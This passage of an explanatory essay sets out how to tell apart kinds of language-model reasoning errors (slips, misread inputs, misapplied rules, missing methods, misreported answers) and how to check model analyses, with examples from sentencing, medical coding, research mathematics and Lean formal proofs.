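Of these questions, only (−3)² can distinguish between a slip and the two faulty rules. Asking (−2)² again can show that the original answer was a slip, but can't show which faulty rule a pupil is using. A pupil who leaves the sign outside will get (−2)³ right, so it isn't a better test, even though it looks harder.

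Expected information gain puts a number on this. It is the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty left afterwards:

$$\text{EIG} = H(\text{before}) - \mathbb{E}\,[H(\text{after})]$$

If all three explanations are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Assuming the pupil follows one of the three rules without further slips, asking for (−3)² removes all of it. Each of the other two questions has a two-in-three chance of leaving two equally likely explanations, so it removes only 0.92 bits on average.

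The first row of the table also applies to repeated sampling of a language model. Repeated sampling is a good way to find out whether an error was a slip, but if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the evaluator should change the question.

Xu and Yu also prove that if the judge sees only the question and the answer, its own reasoning can't add information about what the pupil did. This should discourage evaluators from asking a model to explain a single wrong answer at length. A longer explanation may sound more convincing, but the two faulty rules still fit −4 equally well. Telling them apart requires something new from the pupil, such as written working or another answer.

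There is no evidence yet that the full procedure works with real pupils. Xu and Yu withdrew their performance results because their code had filled the tables with fixed numbers instead of calculating them. The arithmetic showing which questions separate which rules is easy to check without those results, but it covers only the explanations on the list. If the pupil answers 6 to (−3)², which none of the three explanations predicts, the evaluator has to look for a fourth.

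Changing the numbers in the carbon dioxide questions cannot distinguish B from C, because both use the linear formula at every concentration. The evaluator has to change the help in the prompt instead.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The 1,430 to 1 in favour of B over A comes from multiplying ten probabilities, which is valid only if each answer is independent and the success rates are right. Fairly ordinary departures from these assumptions shrink it a great deal:

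| What is different | Odds for B over A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,430 to 1 |
| Under either hypothesis, the four large-increase answers are right or wrong together | 13 to 1 |
| One of the four happens to be right | 19 to 1 |
| The large-increase questions are longer, and a careless model gets only 41% of them right | 19 to 1 |
| The same, but it gets only 20% of them right | 6 to 1 |

**Correlated errors.** Jo and Wilson argue that the usual theories of testing treat errors as random noise, which is reasonable for people but wrong for language models. They write the result on question i as

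$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where θ is the underlying ability on that question and ε is random noise. The terms in between are systematic shifts caused by the wording x, settings h such as temperature, and context c such as earlier messages. If one person wrote all four large-increase questions in the same style, a model that stumbles over that style may fail all four for one reason. Four wrong answers then count as little more than one.

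Wording each question in several ways helps, as long as the evaluator treats all the versions of a question as one group rather than as separate evidence. It also helps to ask each version in a new conversation. *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists constant ability during the test as a basic assumption of cognitive diagnosis models. But Sinha and colleagues found, using running sums, that a language model makes more mistakes when it can see its earlier ones.

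**Lucky successes.** DINA treats guesses as random, but a shortcut that happens to work on a question will work on it every time. Subtracting the false-positive rate will always give the right answer for the clinic patient, so asking the same question twenty times would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion. Changing the numbers exposes such shortcuts. It also protects against rare flukes, such as the programs that were right by coincidence in the study of atmospheric formulas. A single fluke can cut the odds by a factor of 76, as the table above shows.

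**Skills that are matters of degree.** DINA assumes that a solver either has a skill or lacks it. Ma and colleagues note that this can be too simple for a subject like reading, and Jo and Wilson let skills take any value when they applied the model to AI. A model might know both formulas but choose the logarithmic one for only a quarter of the large increases. It would fail all four questions 32% of the time (0.75⁴), so the ten answers favour B over this model by only 2.6 to 1. Four questions are therefore enough to show that a model usually fails, but too few to show that it always does.

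**Longer problems.** If the altered questions need more steps, even a model with the full method will fail them more often. At a constant slip rate, a model that gets 80% of the short questions right would get only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of questions with four times as many steps. Slips can also become more frequent during a long task, as they did in the running sums, which would lower the figure further. The best safeguard is to include control questions that are just as long but still within the range of the familiar formula. If the model gets those right, length can't explain its failures on the altered questions.

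### What each pattern suggests

These are the patterns that an evaluator is most likely to see, with the explanation that each one favours and the main rival that it leaves open:

| Pattern of results | Favours | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| Right on familiar problems, but gives the old method's answers on altered ones | Condition fault | Missing method: the model has no replacement |
| As above, but a bare warning is enough to correct it | Condition fault | Chance, if nobody reran the problem without the warning |
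| A warning doesn't help, but stating the formula does | Missing method | Condition fault: the model has the formula but doesn't recall it |
| Usually right on the same problem, with scattered wrong answers | Execution slip | A gap that the model gets past in different ways |
| The same wrong answer on every try | Missing method | Binding fault: the model misreads the question the same way each time |
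| Right once someone labels the quantities | Binding fault | Condition fault: the labels also showed which figure applies |
| Accuracy falls with length, but the model's program gives the right answer | Execution slip | The model recalled a standard program |
| The trace reaches the right result, but the answer differs | Reporting fault | Something other than the trace produced the answer |
| Right at first, but wrong with new numbers | Shortcut or recalled answer | Execution slip on harder numbers |

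The same wrong answer on every try is probably the easiest pattern to misread, because it looks like ignorance. If the model always answers 90% to the disease question, the evaluator could ask it to explain what the 90% in the question refers to before solving the problem. A model that says "90% of people who test positive are ill" has misread the question. If it restates the figure correctly and still answers 90%, a missing method becomes more likely, and the next step is to ask for the rule by name.

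Results from different rows can support each other, but an evaluator shouldn't simply multiply their odds. A warning, a request to list formulas and a hundred extra samples may all fail because of one confusing phrase in the original question. Failures on three differently worded problems would be better evidence that the model lacks the method.

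## Deciding how far to rely on a model's analysis

Most of the tests so far involve asking a model new questions with known answers. Someone with a single analysis and no answer key can't do that, but can still look for each kind of fault in the analysis itself.

### A check for each fault

Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Tasks over Application Manuals*, work through a real US federal sentencing case that makes a good example. The court needs a number called the offense level, and a manual of about 600 pages explains how to compute it. The defendant faced three charges:

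- **Bank-fraud conspiracy:** 7 levels to start with, plus 16 for the money lost, 2 for the number of victims, 2 for sophisticated means and 3 for the defendant's role. That makes 30.
- **Marijuana conspiracy:** 24 levels to start with, plus 2 for the premises and 3 for the role. That makes 29.
- **Aggravated identity theft:** this charge stays outside the calculation.

A grouping rule adds 2 to the higher total, which makes 32. The defendant gets 3 levels off for accepting responsibility, so the answer is 29. If a model had produced this calculation, a reader could check it as follows:

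| Possible fault | Check | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Execution slip | Redo the arithmetic outside the model | Do 7, 16, 2, 2 and 3 make 30? |
| Binding fault | Trace each input to its source | Do the case documents support the loss behind the 16? |
| Condition fault | List each rule's conditions and compare them with the facts | Does the grouping rule cover identity theft? |
| Missing method | Solve the problem another way | Does someone who starts from the manual also get 29? |
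| Reporting fault | Compare the end of the working with the answer | Did the model report 29, or the 32 from the line before? |

A check for one fault can easily miss another. For example, a model that left out the grouping rule would output 27 with all its sums correct, so checking the sums would not reveal the error.

Few readers have time to check everything, so they should start with whatever could change the decision. In the disease question, reducing the test's detection rate from 90% to 85% only lowers the answer from 9.2% to 8.7%. Replacing the 1% disease rate with the clinic's 30% raises it to 81%, so the disease rate is the first thing to check.

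### Correcting the arithmetic

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much correct arithmetic helps. Four reasoning models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to predict the output of short programs by reasoning alone. Their accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of input. Computation errors caused nearly half of the failures on valid inputs.

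For 439 of these errors, the researchers used a line of code to compute the value the model had miscalculated, then gave the model that value along with the correct part of its reasoning. Wrong answers fell to 181, a reduction of about 58%. In the remaining cases, the models misused the corrected value, had also misread a loop or a condition, or made new mistakes.

This is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show how much a calculator would help an ordinary user, because the researchers knew which answers were wrong and had already found the faulty step. They also didn't report how many answers would have come right if the models had simply tried again. But a reader can often do better than correcting one step and letting the model continue. Here, running the whole program would have given the right output every time.

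Comparing the answer with the working also catches some errors. In about 8% of the failures on valid inputs, the model reasoned correctly but reported a different answer. In one case, it reached the string "aaayyyaba" but then wrote "aaayyyaab".

### Choosing an analysis and carrying it out

Models that analyse data usually write and run code to do the arithmetic. This leaves fewer calculation mistakes to find, but the code can run without errors and still answer the wrong question.

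In *EpidemIQs* (2025), a team of AI agents modelled epidemics. About 60% of its failures came from faulty logic or methods and about 30% from false assumptions, while algebra mistakes were rare. In one case, the agents had to test a plan to vaccinate people with exactly ten contacts. They added their own assumption that the number of contacts followed a Poisson distribution, which is mathematically convenient but left very few people with ten, so the plan looked inefficient or impossible. Asking where the distribution came from would have revealed the error, but recomputing the results would not.

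*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) labels the first error in each incorrect data analysis. Better models made fewer mistakes about the task's scope and which variables to use, but kept making errors in choosing or applying the analytical method. These method errors were most common in prediction tasks, at 37.7%, compared with 13.4% in descriptive ones. The paper puts choosing the wrong method and misapplying the right one in the same category, so its results don't show which problem persists.

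*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) scores the research design and the numerical estimate separately. If a model has to find out whether a training scheme raised wages, for example, choosing whom to compare the trainees with is part of the design, and calculating the difference in wages is part of the estimate. The benchmark also supplies standard code for the calculation, so an evaluator can tell a bad design from a bad implementation.

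*CausalVerify* (2026) checks whether a model recognises the method, specifies the design, writes code that runs, and recovers the right quantity. The choice of design mattered a great deal, but even the reference design didn't guarantee the right result. So a reader who recognises the name of a suitable method in a report has checked only part of the analysis.

For binding faults, readers need to know where each input came from. *Fail Loudly* (2026) found that an agent that repeatedly checked its own work still made errors without visible signs of trouble. Its proposed system, RADAR, links the agent's choices to the relevant places in the source files and records how much of the data the agent looked at. Readers can likewise ask any model for the file, column or page behind each number and how the source defines it. They then have to open the source, because a model can also misreport where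 a number came from.

### A wrong turn early on

The sentencing case came from a benchmark in which GPT-5, a model from 2025, had to follow long official manuals, with tools to search them. The researchers tried four ways of organising the work, and the best got the exact offense level in 15.5% of 200 cases. On average, the answers were off by two or three levels, and three levels can add tens of months to a sentence.

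The other task was medical coding, which means turning a hospital discharge summary into a list of standard diagnosis codes. The 1,000 cases had about 13 codes each, and GPT-5 got the whole list right at most 1% of the time.

That 1% makes the model look worse than it was. Even someone who got each code right 90% of the time would get all 13 right in only about a quarter of cases. But even in the setup where it found the most codes, GPT-5 found only 37% of the correct ones, and 59% of the codes it gave were right. Some of the prompts included an instruction to leave out doubtful codes, which probably lowered the 37% figure. The reference answers may also contain mistakes, since they came from hospital coders and from lawyers' sentencing memos.

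Soni and colleagues then read 50 failed attempts, 25 from each task, and looked for the point where each first went wrong. In 38 of them, the main problem was what they call global inconsistency. In medical coding, this usually meant the model chose the wrong term or family of codes early on and continued coherently from there. In sentencing, it either started from the wrong guideline or combined the charges without checking the overall result. Of the other 12 attempts, seven stopped too early and five missed a required element.

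GPT-5 had access to the procedure, so many of these errors look like condition faults. Some may have a simpler cause, such as a search that missed the right page. The researchers didn't try to separate the two causes.

When an analysis starts with a wrong choice, its later steps will agree with each other because they all follow from that choice. It is better to check the earliest choice first, by finding the most plausible alternative in the manual and comparing both with the facts. The reader should also look for facts in the case that the analysis never mentions. In one example, opioid painkillers caused a patient's constipation, and the manual required a separate code for the drug's side effect. A list with only the constipation code would be incomplete, even though that code was correct.

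### Premises that nobody justified

Research mathematics has no manual to check a proof against, so readers often check the citations instead. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* shows how little this can reveal about a proof. Its June 2026 audit covered eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, wrote for three research questions. An automatic search matched 16 of the 22 citations, and the audit didn't confirm that any were invented. Yet every proof relied on at least one important claim that the model hadn't justified.

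One problem was to determine whether two probability measures are equivalent, which roughly means that the same events are impossible under both. The model wrote that one of them was equivalent to a simpler, well-known measure and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". That claim was false, and because the whole problem depended on it, the model's otherwise correct reasoning led to the wrong answer.

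The auditors also tried an automatic check for such claims. A program searched for phrases like "well-known" and "standard argument", and a language model judged whether each one introduced an important claim without support. The check found a problem in four of the eight proofs. The other four had no such phrase around the faulty premise. One of them used a real theorem about an integral, but the point of the question was an extra factor in the integral that the theorem doesn't cover.

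According to the audit, comparing the conditions of every named theorem with the problem would have caught three of the four missed proofs. That seems plausible, but the auditors didn't test it. Because all eight proofs had a wrong or incomplete result, the audit can't show how often the check would wrongly flag a sound proof. The sample is also small, only one person judged the premises, and the auditors picked questions on which other models had already made this kind of mistake.

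The citation search can also return the wrong source. It matched a reference to a real theorem with a paper on gravitational waves because the two shared an author's surname. Even a perfect search would show only that the theorem exists. To check whether the theorem's conditions are met, the reader has to open the source, copy out the conditions and find the line in the model's proof that establishes each one. Telling the model to be careful is no substitute, since a general warning barely helped models that were using the wrong atmospheric formula.

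### Getting a second opinion

When a method is in doubt, checking its steps can't show whether it is the right method. The reader needs to solve the problem another way or try the method on a case where the answer is obvious. For the clinic patient, subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate gives 81%, and so does Bayes' rule. But if nobody has the disease, a patient who tests positive has zero chance of being ill. Bayes' rule gives that answer, while subtraction still gives 81%.

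Asking another model is easier, but its errors may not be independent. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, and their wrong answers rarely match by chance. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time. If one question in ten leads both to the same mistake, that falls to about 88%.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found persistent disagreement between models labelling data, even among frontier models, which is some evidence that models have different weaknesses. But the open models that tried the atmospheric problems all failed on the same seven mechanisms, and models asked to judge written solutions missed most of the misstated rules that researchers had planted. An analysis is therefore worth checking even when models agree on it, and worth checking more closely when they disagree.

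Human reviewers aren't always independent either. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents randomly chosen preferences about how to analyse data. Expert analysts working with these agents followed the preferences in 86% of choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting. Several options may have been reasonable, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But an expert's approval adds little evidence for a choice if the expert would have approved a different one just as readily. Reviewers can reduce this problem if, before reading the model's analysis, they write down which method and population they would use.

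### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians can have a computer check every step of a proof. In Lean, the most popular language for this, a proof can use a theorem only after showing that the theorem's conditions hold. Lean would therefore have rejected the proof that misused the theorem about an integral.

Until recently, formally checking a proof took too much work for everyday use. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human labour (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with access to a frontier model check their own results.

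On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines long, found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

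These checks establish that the proof is correct, even though people are still working out how it works. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. This incomplete understanding doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

However, the programs can't decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A person has to read it. The statement is about the zeros of the zeta function, written ζ, and in ordinary notation it is

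$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The condition s ≠ 1 shows how easily a statement can go wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so its library assigns one. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who wrote the library's definition and describe the work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), originally left out this condition. If the assigned value had happened to be zero, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis. As Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains, the value is about −0.977, so the omission did no harm.

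A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is a more dangerous mistake than a false statement, because its proof will pass every check, while a false statement can't be proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the Lean code covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

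How much people still have to read also varies. The Riemann statement takes only a few lines and uses definitions that experts have carefully checked. The statement in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult ones.

Outside mathematics, the hardest part of a formal proof is usually stating the right claim to prove. Lean could prove that 0.009 divided by 0.0981 is about 9.2%, and that Bayes' rule gives this answer for a disease rate of 1%. Neither proof would help the patient's doctor, because whether the 1% rate applies to the patient depends on facts about the clinic.

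### Judging capability from failures and explanations

A user wants to know whether one answer is right, but someone assessing a dangerous capability needs to know what a model could do for a determined person with tools and time. They can therefore draw different conclusions from the same errors.

If a model gets each step of a 300-step task right 99% of the time, and one slip ruins the result, it will succeed about 5% of the time. If a tool removed 58% of the slips, the success rate would rise to about 28%. (The 58% comes from Abdollahi and colleagues and is only illustrative, because they measured corrected answers, not slips per step.) The model would have learned nothing new, but an evaluator who had tested it without the tool would have badly underestimated it.

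Retries can help even more, but only if the user can recognise a success. An attacker can see whether a program has broken into a computer, and so can discard the failures. A patient given ten different diagnoses, nine of them wrong, is no better off, because the patient can't tell which one is right.

When a model knows a method but slips in applying it, the failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't do something should show that it still fails when given a calculator or code interpreter, many attempts, and the procedure in the prompt. Even then, the model might succeed with help that the developer didn't try.

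A good explanation of a method is weak evidence that a model will use it reliably. The models in the potemkin study often failed to use concepts they had defined correctly, and in the mathematics audit, some of the most confident phrases introduced the false premises. A hospital considering a model for diagnosis should test it on patients like its own, including some for whom the usual disease rate is wrong, and count how often its first diagnosis is correct.
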